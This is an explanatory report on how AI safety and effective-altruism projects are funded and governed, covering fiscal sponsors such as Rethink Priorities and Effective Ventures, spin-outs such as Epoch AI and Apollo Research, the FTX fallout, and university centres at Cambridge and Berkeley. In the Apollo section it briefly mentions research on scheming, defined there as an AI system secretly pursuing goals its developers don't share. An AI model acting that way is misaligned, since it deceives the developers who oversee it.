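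Epoch and Apollo both started inside Rethink Priorities, a US charity that researches animal welfare, global health and risks from AI. Its Special Projects programme sponsors outside teams, in effect under Model A. According to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*, its staff keep a project's accounts and run its payroll, and can also recruit its employees, help them apply for US and UK work visas, train its managers and organise its events. In countries where Rethink Priorities has no legal entity, it hires through an employer of record, a company that acts as the legal employer there. By the end of 2025 the programme had supported 15 projects, spent $19.7 million on their direct costs, taken on 114 staff for them and made 32 successful visa applications.

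Fees for new projects typically start at 14 per cent, which would be $42,000 if applied to the whole of a $300,000 grant. Ashgro would charge $15,000 to $30,000. The higher fee could easily be worthwhile for a team about to hire five people in three countries, but a lone researcher with no plans to hire would be paying for recruitment support they wouldn't use.

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, credits the programme with freeing "hundreds of hours of work" and says that Epoch could not have managed its hiring rounds without it. Apollo's chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says the programme let Apollo launch far more quickly. Rethink Priorities chose both testimonials, but they are consistent with the seven hiring rounds the programme completed for its projects in 2024 alone.

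It offered much less help with finding donors. When Rethink Priorities invited applications for 2024, it asked for projects that had or expected funding. Its staff would review grant applications but couldn't write them or speak to funders on a project's behalf.

The same invitation promised that founders would "maintain autonomy and decision-making authority" while Rethink Priorities provided operational support and financial oversight. Rethink Priorities' *Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* (2025) states that a project counts as one of the charity's own programmes if its donors or founders grant the charity "variance power", meaning legal ownership of the money and the final decision on how to use it. At the end of 2024, the charity's own net assets included $1,938,314 for Apollo and $1,364,883 for Epoch.

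So the founders decided what to research and whom to hire because Rethink Priorities let them. Its board could overrule them, and US tax rules on a sponsor's discretion and control prevented Rethink Priorities from giving up that power. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, another project that Rethink Priorities sponsors, says in *Governance* that it is accountable to the Rethink Priorities board. Apollo Research told donors on its donation page that Rethink Priorities would assign "100% of your funds" to Apollo. Rethink Priorities could intend to do that, but it couldn't bind itself to do so unconditionally.

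The projects' money had some protection. Donors had restricted it, and Rethink Priorities excluded all $6.56 million it held for sponsored projects when it calculated how much it could spend on general operations. But the projects still shared its banking risk, because Rethink Priorities' deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit by about $17.7 million. A bank failure could have cost Epoch and Apollo money they had no power to move.

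### Epoch AI's separate charity

Epoch's founders set up a new charity, Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc., well before they left Rethink Priorities. Siviq's *Epoch Artificial Intelligence Inc*, a profile based on the charity's first tax return, reports $180,010 in revenue and $84,231 in expenses for 2024. Its four officers each worked one to four hours a week without pay. The charity already had $100,000 of income from services, but Rethink Priorities' *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) still listed Epoch as a sponsored project for that year.

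In the same tax return, as Siviq reproduces it, Rethink Priorities reported a research grant of $3,080,000 to Epoch's new charity. The charity recorded only $80,010 in contributions in 2024, so almost none of the grant had arrived by the end of that year. Rethink Priorities had about $3.1 million in grants promised but not yet paid, and it separately held $1,364,883 for Epoch. Epoch therefore began 2025 with about $4.4 million still at its old sponsor.

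The handover probably happened in early 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Epoch AI* lists Rethink Priorities as still the receiving charity for Jaan Tallinn's $600,000 donation, which Epoch dates to January 2025. By the end of the year Rethink Priorities was calling Epoch a "previously sponsored project". Neither organisation gives a reason for the move in its funding documents, but cost could have been one. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $4,132,488 in April 2024, and a 14 per cent fee on that grant would have been about $579,000, although a project of Epoch's size may have paid a lower rate.

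Independence let Epoch's managers choose how to invest its funds. Rethink Priorities, its former sponsor, kept all its money in cash. Epoch AI's *Funders* discloses that Epoch now holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio, so that it would have more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. A sponsor responsible for ten projects, several of them about insects, might reasonably have refused to make those investments.

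Epoch lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The totals below leave out a December 2025 donation from Schmidt Sciences because Epoch gives no amount for it.

| Period | Open Philanthropy, later Coefficient Giving | Other listed donors | Main funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to December 2024 | $13,203,611 | $180,000 | 99% |
| 2025 | $8,570,000 | $1,385,000 | 86% |
| January to October 2026 | $26,072,096 | $646,000 | 98% |

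Epoch's donors other than Coefficient Giving gave much more in 2025 than in the sponsored years, but several of them, including Tallinn, were already close to AI safety. In October 2026, a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving restored the earlier split between it and the other donors. The clearest example of a philanthropic donor from outside EA is Schmidt Sciences, the science funder set up by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. It paid for a pilot that added unsolved problems to FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics test for AI models.

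Paying clients are a better sign that Epoch's funding has broadened. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted a report on the electricity needed to train AI. Epoch says it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and to spend any profit mainly on its public research. It doesn't publish what each client paid, so it's unclear how large this income is relative to the grants.

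Leaving the sponsor can't explain all of this work. Anthropic commissioned a small pilot in 2024, and Epoch dates its work for the UK department and the electricity institute to 2024 and 2025, so some of it probably started under Rethink Priorities. The investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia Capital Global Equities appear only from 2025, and the EU AI Office from 2026. They may have come to Epoch because it was independent or because it had become better known.

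### Apollo Research's conversion into a company

Apollo launched in 2023 with some starter funding and sought $4 million to $6 million more. In its launch announcement, it told potential donors that it had charitable status through Rethink Priorities. Open Philanthropy supported Apollo in June 2023 and later recommended a further $2,178,700 for general support. Apollo was still a sponsored project when it received the general support, so a team doesn't have to leave its sponsor to get flexible money.

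On 20 January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' financial interests. One reason was that Apollo thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet the fast-growing demand for its research and its tests of AI models. It also wanted to build products, beginning with tools that monitor AI coding agents, and to help create a market for safety.

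The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, joined by Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Common Metal, SAIF and several others, including the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo said that investors had offered more than it wanted to take. Of the three organizations, Apollo is the strongest example of independence opening a new kind of funding, because a sponsored project has no shares to sell. Some of the investors may already have had ties to the field, since Apollo described them as people who "understand and support our mission".

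The change made donations and grants harder to get, because gifts to a company aren't tax-deductible and private foundations must exercise expenditure responsibility when they make grants to one. Apollo still expected philanthropy to pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

Converting also raised a question that MATS and Epoch didn't face. Donors had paid for Apollo's early research as a charitable activity, and under US law a charity can't simply give its assets to a business whose owners may profit from them. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price, which the announcement doesn't disclose. Because Apollo chose the valuer, the charity's board had good reason to check the figure itself.

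The unspent donations also had to stay in charitable use. When it made the announcement, Apollo had not decided what to do with them, but it intended to spend them in line with the nonprofit's mission. It suggested research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, and support for others who test AI models. Apollo also said it had told foundations from the beginning that it might become a company, and had raised the possibility publicly in 2023.

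Rethink Priorities' board had been legally responsible for keeping Apollo's work charitable. To replace that oversight, Apollo reserved one of the company's three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. It will reserve a second such seat once the board grows to six. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, took the first. The other two directors can outvote him, so the strength of this protection depends on what other powers the company's rules give him. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

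By May 2026 Apollo Research had opened an office in San Francisco and was hiring for both its research and its monitoring work.

### The steps of an orderly spin-out

A project that wants to leave should create its new legal entity while the sponsor is still running everything. MATS Research filed a return for 2023, before it left BERI, on the short form for very small charities. Epoch's new charity had unpaid officers and a tiny budget in 2024. Starting early gives the founders time to appoint a board, open bank accounts and buy insurance while the sponsor still pays the staff.

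If the new entity is to be a charity, it must then apply to the IRS, and some funders won't pay it until the IRS approves. SPARC, a coalition of academic libraries, had this problem in 2025 while becoming an independent nonprofit. It planned to move its membership dues and some grants to the new entity immediately (SPARC, 2025). Other funders wanted a recognised charity to hold their grants, so SPARC contracted with the Global Fairness Initiative to keep the money until the IRS decided. A project on good terms with its old sponsor can ask the sponsor to do the same.

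The sponsor next has to release the unspent grants. It should check what each funder's agreement allows and get any consent it needs, and then it can grant the balance to the new charity. This may take a while. BERI sent MATS Research $1,000 on 29 January 2024, which looks like a test of the bank details, and $499,000 four days later. Two payments of $500,000 followed in May and June, and a last one of $450,000 in March 2025. MATS lists all of these as donations, but they were probably the remainder of grants that BERI had accepted on MATS's behalf.

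New grants may also keep going through the old sponsor for a while. In May 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support for MATS, months after MATS Research had begun receiving money. It did not recommend a grant directly to the new charity until a month later, when its *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records one of $3,382,029. A project in this position has to keep track of three sets of accounts and make sure that no two funders pay for the same expense.

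Tax returns and donor lists show less about how staff move to the new entity. Each employee needs a new contract, and the entity must have payroll, health insurance and pensions ready on the first day. This is harder with staff abroad. Rethink Priorities employs people in Britain through a UK subsidiary that a departing project can't take with it, and MATS has since set up its own British company.

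Work visas usually need the most notice. UK Skilled Worker and US H-1B visas are tied to an employer, so the new organisation generally has to qualify as a visa sponsor and complete the paperwork before the employee can transfer. A researcher whose visa isn't ready on the planned date may have to stay on the fiscal sponsor's payroll for a few more months, and the two organisations should agree in advance who will pay for that.

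Contracts and intellectual property come last because they depend on everything else. The sponsor signed the project's agreements with clients, landlords and software suppliers, and many of these can't pass to a new organisation without the other party's consent. The sponsor can grant the project's code and data, like its money, to another charity with a similar purpose, but a company must buy them at a fair price. All of this is easier if the original sponsorship agreement covers it, because a sponsor has little reason to negotiate generously with a project that is about to stop paying fees.

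### Projects that leave no trace

MATS, Epoch and Apollo are a poor guide to how a typical sponsored project fares. They are well known because they succeeded, and each had a large funder's backing within its first year. Rethink Priorities was also selective. By the end of 2025 it had received 195 expressions of interest in sponsorship and supported 15 projects, about one for every 13. Some of the others may have found another sponsor or founded a charity, and some may never have started.

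Projects that end under a sponsor are hard to count. An independent US charity that closes must file a final tax return, but a sponsored project has no return of its own, so its last grant runs out inside the sponsor's accounts. Condor Camp, which brought talented university students together to discuss the world's most pressing problems, appears among the projects that Rethink Priorities supported in 2024, but not among those with money left at the end of that year. The accounts don't show whether it closed, moved elsewhere or spent its last grant while waiting for the next one.

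Sponsorship can also make it easier to close a project that fails. The founders don't have to dissolve a corporation, and the sponsor can put any leftover money towards a similar purpose. For a team testing an idea that may not work, this could matter as much as being able to start quickly.

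## Effective Ventures: one sponsor's crisis and its effect on every project

The projects at Effective Ventures (EV) had less choice about when to leave their sponsor than Epoch AI and Apollo Research did, because EV decided to close. EV was a pair of charities, one British and one American, that housed many of the best-known organisations in effective altruism. One of its major donors, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud. For more than a year, FTX's donations caused legal and practical problems for every project at EV, including those that had received none of the money.

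### About a dozen projects in two charities

EV started in 2011 as an umbrella for two new projects: 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that help with the world's most pressing problems, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. By November 2022 EV housed about a dozen projects, including BlueDot Impact, which taught online courses on AI safety and other subjects, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that had earlier left Oxford University. It also housed EA Funds, which made grants to small projects and individual researchers, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and supports local groups.

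Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of the American charity in January 2023, has put the projects' combined budget at more than $100 million. EV had grown quickly. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Effective Ventures Foundation*, part of the register for England and Wales, lists income of £15.5 million for the year to June 2020 and £140.6 million for the year to June 2022. The 2022 figure includes the American charity, but the 2020 figure may not.

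The projects were legally part of the British charity, EV UK, the American one, EV US, or both, much as they would be under Model A. Until December 2022, EV UK was also the sole member of EV US, much like a company's only shareholder.

A new project could start quickly at EV, as at other sponsors, but it could also hire and accept tax-deductible donations in both Britain and the US, which would be hard for a sponsor with only one charity. Established projects could also swap balances between EV's two charities. In the year to June 2023, CEA gave 80,000 Hours £2,025,000 from its balance at EV UK and took the same amount from 80,000 Hours's balance at EV US, so that 80,000 Hours had more to spend in Britain. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), CEA made a similar swap of £1,316,240 with Forethought,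 a research project. The donor gave permission for both swaps.

EV UK charged projects for the central staff and services they used. Its support costs, which also include office rent, give a rough idea of the price. The figures below come from the 2023 accounts and from Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). The percentages exclude the FTX settlement in 2023 and a property loss in 2025.

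| Year to June | Support costs | Share of spending | Professional fees, part of support costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £2.1 million | 6% | £0.2 million |
| 2023 | £7.5 million | 14% | £1.9 million |
| 2024 | £6.2 million | 18% | £1.7 million |
| 2025 | £4.4 million | 15% | £0.5 million |

In 2022 EV UK looked cheap next to Rethink Priorities, whose fees typically start at 14 per cent. It was probably cheap because it had too few support staff. Over the following year its average number of project staff rose from 36 to 86, while its support staff rose only from 13 to 16. According to Robinson, EV's only in-house lawyer in mid-2022 had just started and covered every project that operated in Britain. Neither EV UK nor EV US had a chief executive, so volunteer board members made many decisions that executives would make elsewhere.

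### From FTX's bankruptcy to the decision to close

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Eight days later, EV UK reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. At the time, EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, according to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024). Two of EV UK's trustees had roles in FTX's philanthropy. Nick Beckstead was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund. The other trustees ring-fenced the FTX money and excluded the two men from decisions about the bankruptcy. They also obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency, which protects people who have to deal with money they suspect is criminal.

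Some projects had already spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Robinson calls this a clear mistake, because the projects were in effect spending unrestricted funds that EV had not allocated to them. A likely example is an EV UK project to provide accommodation in Oxford. EV UK had expected the FTX Foundation to pay for it, but no dedicated funding arrived, and EV UK's accounts show that the project was £133,627 in deficit by June 2023.

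Having two charities made some losses harder to manage. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high-school students, received all its funding through EV US but also spent money through EV UK. When EV US ring-fenced what remained after FTX's collapse, EV UK was left £1,403,659 short and covered the gap from unrestricted funds. It also covered £137,524 for Project Solve, another programme for young people, which closed because FTX had been its only source of funding. Covering the two shortfalls used about £1.54 million that EV UK could have spent on other work.

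The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022. It examined how well the trustees had protected the charity's property and managed conflicts of interest. In February 2023 the trustees reported a second serious incident, an old safeguarding matter involving a former trustee and unrelated to FTX, and the inquiry dealt with that too.

EV also had to settle with FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the exchange's creditors. An estate can try to recover gifts that a company made before it failed, even if the recipients did nothing wrong. EV UK paid $4,246,503, recorded in its accounts as £3,340,021. In November, Cameron (2023) reported in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* that EV US had agreed to pay more than $22.5 million. EV later gave the combined total as $26,786,503, which puts EV US's share at $22,540,000.

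The total equalled everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. According to EV, the money came either from FTX originally or from donors who supported using it for the settlement. The projects therefore didn't have to contribute donations they had raised for their own work. In return, the estate released EV UK from all possible claims.

EV had meanwhile hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. Legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000, enough to pay for our three researchers' project, at $300,000 a year, for two and a half years. EV declined to publish the details, partly to protect people who had spoken in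 confidence and partly to keep its legal privilege, the right to withhold communications with lawyers. Outsiders therefore can't tell what Mintz learned about poor judgement short of a crime.

In November 2023 EV UK's trustees decided to move every project into an independent legal entity and to sponsor no new ones. The board of EV US made the same decision. By then most of the projects wanted to leave.

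The Charity Commission closed its inquiry on 22 May 2024. It concluded that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently after FTX's collapse, and it found no unmanaged conflict of interest over FTX's donations. In its press release, the Charity Commission (2024) also reported no improper conduct by the trustees. It was more critical of how EV UK had operated before the crisis. New trustees hadn't had to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, and neither trustees nor employees had received formal training on the subject. It was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for EV or for the FTX Foundation. EV UK had financial policies but hadn't followed them or reviewed them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

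### How one project's donor became every project's risk

Suppose the three researchers had joined EV in early 2022 with their $300,000 grant from a cautious foundation. They had never dealt with FTX, but another project at EV accepted an FTX donation. Legally, EV accepted that donation, because neither project was a separate organisation.

When FTX fails, its estate has a claim against EV. The researchers' grant is restricted to their research, which may protect it from EV's creditors, depending on the country and on how carefully EV has managed its accounts. The restriction doesn't protect EV's central reserves, which pay for the lawyers and finance staff the researchers rely on. If EV became insolvent, the researchers would also lose their employer.

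EV UK's free reserves, the unrestricted money it hadn't set aside or tied up in property, fell from £11.8 million in June 2022 to £1.6 million a year later, partly because it changed how it calculated them. In June 2024 they were £1.3 million below zero, which the trustees considered temporary because EV UK was selling property.

A careless public remark by someone at one project could have strengthened a lawsuit against the whole charity, so in November and December 2022 EV required its staff and board members to get central approval before saying anything publicly about FTX. From February 2023 they needed approval only for comments on EV's relationship with FTX or on its legal structure, but some were unsure what had changed and stayed quiet. Legal privilege also works differently in Britain and the United States, so EV's leaders had to be careful even about what the two charities told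 each other. In *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, the British charity's leaders warned that legal complications would probably limit their updates until the inquiry ended.

The projects had different interests in discussing FTX publicly. CEA might have wanted to explain itself to the community it served, while a project that rarely spoke in public had nothing to gain. Both would have borne the cost of a lawsuit.

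EV then began to check the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to EV or any of its projects. Robinson doubts that these checks would have exposed FTX, because EV's screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misconduct. He thinks discovering the fraud would have taken at least an expert financial audit. The checks could still identify a donor with a known history of misconduct, which is useful to a charity whose dozen projects would share the consequences.

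EV also kept a central list of people whose money it would refuse. It gave more weight than before to judgements about a donor's character, even when nobody had alleged a crime. At least one project decided not to approach a potential donor because of the new process. Some fundraisers didn't know all the names on the list, so a project could have spent months getting to know a donor whom EV would then reject, though Robinson knew of no case of this happening.

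Like any sponsor, EV made its projects eligible for more donations, but its list also ruled out some donors that an independent project might have accepted. This was a reasonable way to protect the other projects, since a bad donor to one would have put all of them at risk. It also meant that a project looking for money outside the usual EA funders needed donors whom people inside EV found acceptable.

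FTX had not taken EV far outside its usual circle of donors, since two EV UK trustees also held roles in FTX's philanthropy. After FTX failed, EV UK still depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which provided £7.1 million of its £11.2 million in grants and donations in the year to June 2025. EV UK had three trustees that year, with legal authority over its projects, and one of them, Eli Rose, worked for Open Philanthropy. According to the accounts of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), he had significant influence over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions for EV's projects.

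### Robinson's assessment and the response to it

Robinson published a long personal account of the crisis and the reforms that followed. He joined after FTX's collapse, so he had little reason to defend the earlier management. But he helped make many of the later decisions and went on to lead CEA, so his judgement of the reforms isn't independent.

He believes fiscal sponsors can be useful if well run. Several project leaders told him during the crisis that joining EV had been the right choice, and other organisations were still asking to join. He expects some projects, especially small ones, to find it harder to run their own operations. He would welcome a new sponsor for EA projects, but thinks building one from scratch would be better than reforming EV.

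Most of the structural faults he describes arose because EV grew faster than its management did. EV had designed its systems for a much smaller organisation. Its board members worked more hours than those of a typical nonprofit, but they had less time for each project because they oversaw so many. EV had no policy for a project that ran out of money or took a risk that endangered the others, and it hadn't told projects how much risk EV as a whole was willing to accept. Some projects sought publicity while others avoided it, and some made grants though most did not, so a rule that suited one could easily hamper another. Decisions that affected both charities also took longer because there were two boards and, later, two chief executives.

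Only some of these faults apply to sponsorship in general. A sponsor can hire lawyers and accountants before it takes on another ten projects, and it can refuse projects whose risks don't fit with the rest. But it can't remove the shared liability while its projects are part of one legal entity. Robinson gives the example of GovAI and Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and sees very little benefit to either in sharing a legal entity.

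The research seems to have survived the crisis well. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), GovAI's fellowships grew from 30 people to 39 in that financial year. Applications for its winter programme rose from about 300 to more than 1,500 in a year. Public interest in AI was growing quickly, so EV deserves little credit for the increase. But the trouble at GovAI's sponsor evidently didn't put off applicants, who may not have known about it.

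The leader of Giving What We Can during the crisis thought that EV's leaders had acted with integrity under serious legal risk, but that the limits on public communication had harmed the community. He also credited EV's staff with helping Giving What We Can become independent with sound governance and working systems.

Other readers were more critical. One argued that EV should have prepared for a large fall in FTX's giving, because cryptocurrency prices could have collapsed even without fraud. Another called it a serious misjudgement to rely so heavily on FTX's future donations that losing them caused a crisis. A reader of the Charity Commission's report was frustrated that a central organisation in a movement critical of ineffective charities had lacked some basic controls. EV's reforms largely support that criticism, since they included rules on budgets, reserves and conflicts of interest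 that many charities of its size would already have had.

Robinson is undecided about whether the restrictions on public statements were a mistake. He thinks they may have prevented undeserved lawsuits, but also that they damaged trust and kept people from understanding what had happened. The effect on trust was visible at the time, but it is impossible to know how many lawsuits the restrictions prevented. EV's leaders repeatedly found that their lawyers' advice had been too broad, and Robinson regrets that they didn't put more effort into understanding the law earlier.

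### The wind-down

In November 2023 EV UK expected its projects to leave within one to two years. Most of them did.

| Project | What it does | Left EV UK |
|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises donors and recommends grants | 1 February 2024 |
| BlueDot Impact | Teaches online courses | 29 February 2024 |
| Giving What We Can | Promotes giving pledges | 31 August 2024 |
| GovAI | Researches AI governance | 15 November 2024 |
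| Forethought | Researches the transition to superintelligent AI | 28 February 2025 |
| 80,000 Hours | Gives career advice | 31 March 2025 |
| Non-Trivial | Runs fellowships for teenagers | 11 April 2025 |

GovAI took about a year to leave after the decision, and 80,000 Hours took about 16 months. They had the same kind of work to do as Epoch and MATS, but EV UK was also trying to release several other projects at the time. It passed money to projects as they left, granting £4.9 million to Giving What We Can's new British charity and £305,889 to Non-Trivial in the year to June 2025. It also transferred office leases to other organisations, which helped cut its future rent commitments from £3.5 million to about £55,000.

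EA Funds instead merged with CEA on 1 July 2025. CEA was the largest project left at EV UK. Its fund held £6.2 million at the end of June 2025, more than half of the charity's remaining restricted money.

EV UK took longer to deal with its property. It had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences. Open Philanthropy supported the purchase with £17 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). In March 2024, EV UK decided to sell the house after the project failed to meet its main funders' standard for further support. A commenter on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey* objected that EV and Open Philanthropy were giving up a possibly valuable project for the sake of appearances, and feared that this would expose other organisations to attack by "any sufficiently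 large online mob".

EV UK first offered the house for the price it had paid, then cut the asking price sharply on valuers' advice. It recorded a loss of £8.6 million and completed the sale in November 2025 for about £6 million. In the year to June 2025, it spent more than £250,000 from its central fund on running the house. That fund's income included charges to the other projects, so some of them may have helped pay for a building they had no use for.

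In accounts that its trustees approved in January 2026, EV UK expected the remaining spin-outs to finish within a year and the charity to wind down "in 2026 or beyond". It had earlier given 2025 as the first possible year. Those accounts, filed in February, were still the newest filing on Companies House's *Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)* in May 2026. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* still listed EV UK on the official register in July 2026, more than two and a half years after its trustees decided to release every project.

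### The Open Collective Foundation

A sponsor can close without a fraudulent donor or an official inquiry. The Open Collective Foundation was a US charity that sponsored more than 600 projects, many of them small community groups. In February 2024 it announced that it would dissolve at the end of the year because its business model was unsustainable. Its fees couldn't cover both its complex services and its payments for the software platform it used.

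The foundation stopped accepting donations for its projects in mid-March, a few weeks after the announcement. Each project had until the end of September to spend its balance or transfer it to another eligible organisation. It could look for a new sponsor, set up its own charity or close. Projects also had to find a new employer for any staff and persuade any regular donors to set up their payments again elsewhere.

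Small projects at the Open Collective Foundation had about seven months to move their money. EV's projects had far more time, and most could pay for professional help. An Open Collective project that wanted to become a public charity and had to file the full application would have needed to apply almost immediately. Even at the IRS's pace in early 2026, the decision could have arrived only weeks before the deadline. Finding a new sponsor was safer for most projects, but hundreds were looking for one at the same time.

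## Research centres at Cambridge and Berkeley: university grants and overhead

A university is much less likely to close than a sponsor such as the Open Collective Foundation. It can also compete for large research grants because it has established professors and an office that knows what science funders require. Two centres at Cambridge used these advantages to raise money from foundations outside the EA community. At Berkeley, EA donors paid for most of a new AI safety centre, but the university gave it students and academic standing that no sponsor could have supplied.

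### The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) researches threats to humanity's survival, including engineered diseases and advanced AI. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*. Its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015. The centre grew quickly to a full-time team of 14, according to CSER's *About us*.

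CSER soon helped Cambridge win the money for a second centre. On 3 December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant, then worth about $15 million, from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research foundation outside the EA community. The grant created the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge would lead with groups at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (2015), CSER's executive director Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that the money would last ten years and pay for about ten new postdoctoral posts. He hoped the long commitment would let talented people expect lasting careers in the field.

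This is better evidence of access to new donors than anything in the records of Ashgro or Rethink Priorities. The Trust had asked for "bold, disruptive thinking", and Cambridge could offer a professor of philosophy, a professor of machine learning and partners at three other leading universities. CSER wrote the proposal with the university's centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities, and Price considered that centre's expertise essential. A few researchers inside a fiscal sponsor would have struggled to put together a similar proposal.

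CSER, as well as Cambridge's name, helped win the grant. The proposal grew out of CSER, which Tallinn had co-founded three years earlier, so a donor from within the AI safety community had helped create the group that later attracted an outside donor.

The Trust's money also paid for a wider range of research. CFI put safe and beneficial AI at its core, but Ó hÉigeartaigh described its remit as broader than CSER's work on catastrophic risk and superintelligence, extending to nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. The grant averaged £1 million a year across four universities and many disciplines, so only part of it went to the questions that most concern AI safety donors. A team that wants all its funding to go towards preventing an AI catastrophe might not want a grant this broad.

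The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which mainly supports research on science, religion and human flourishing, funded CSER's project *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CSER more than $200,000 by June 2022.

In 2023 Cambridge placed CSER and CFI in a new Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with a third centre, for human-inspired AI. The move gave both centres a formal place in the university that didn't depend on one grant, but it didn't guarantee their researchers' salaries. Ó hÉigeartaigh had recognised from the start that CFI would need longer-lasting funding.

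### Berkeley's two centres

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to build AI systems that reliably act in people's interests. Its founder, Stuart Russell, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks. Open Philanthropy supported the centre's launch in August 2016 with $5,555,550 over five years (*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI*, 2016).

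Russell already had three smaller funders for his own research and his students: the Leverhulme Trust (about $1.5 million over ten years), the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology (about $340,000), and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) (about $280,000). He had also applied to the National Science Foundation (NSF) for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years.

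Russell could get money for his research from outside the EA community before CHAI existed. But he had committed most of it, or soon would, and he didn't plan to announce a centre without substantial new funding. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to provide that soon, and it chose not to wait for the NSF's decision, so the centre was created with EA money.

The Leverhulme Trust's $1.5 million was probably Berkeley's share of the Cambridge grant, because Russell led CFI's Berkeley group and both sums covered ten years. Including both sums in a total of outside support for the two universities would therefore probably count the $1.5 million twice.

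Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. That raised its average contribution from about $1.1 million a year to $2.4 million. Russell had estimated in 2016 that a fully funded centre could eventually spend about $7 million a year.

The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab studies dangers from new military technologies, including the use of AI in nuclear command systems. Founders Pledge announced $1.86 million in seed money for the lab in *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*. Founders Pledge also funds projects at Ashgro and MATS, so it is another donor from the existing community, although some of the entrepreneurs whose money it distributes may have no connection with EA.

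| Recipient | Funder | Amount | Outside the EA community? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI, Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million over ten years | Yes |
| CSER, Cambridge | Templeton World Charity Foundation | A project grant | Yes |
| CSER, Cambridge | Survival and Flourishing Fund | More than $200,000 by June 2022 | No |
| Russell's group, Berkeley | Leverhulme Trust | About $1.5 million over ten years, probably part of the £10 million | Yes |
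| Russell's group, Berkeley | DARPA | About $280,000 | Yes |
| Russell's group, Berkeley | Future of Life Institute | About $340,000 | No, an established AI safety funder |
| CHAI, Berkeley | Open Philanthropy | $17.5 million in two grants | No |
| CHAI, Berkeley | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Nearly $780,000 by June 2022 | No |
| CHAI, Berkeley | EA Funds | More than $120,000 by June 2022 | No |
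| Berkeley Risk and Security Lab | Founders Pledge | $1.86 million | No |

The figures for CHAI's two smaller EA donors come from EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. Donor lists can miss outside money, because a professor at a centre may also hold government grants in their own name. Such a grant might pay for a student's AI safety research without appearing among the centre's donations.

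### What a university supplies besides a bank account

MATS and Ashgro's projects can train researchers, but a university can also award them the PhD they will usually need for an academic career. CHAI began with Russell, three other Berkeley professors and four professors at Cornell and Michigan, all of whom could supervise students. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would secure AI safety's place within mainstream AI research. It had found that successful attempts to build new fields very often included founding academic centres.

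Universities can also hire foreign researchers more easily. In the United States, they are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas, whereas most other employers must enter a lottery. Large British universities have long held licences to sponsor skilled workers, which a new nonprofit would first have to obtain.

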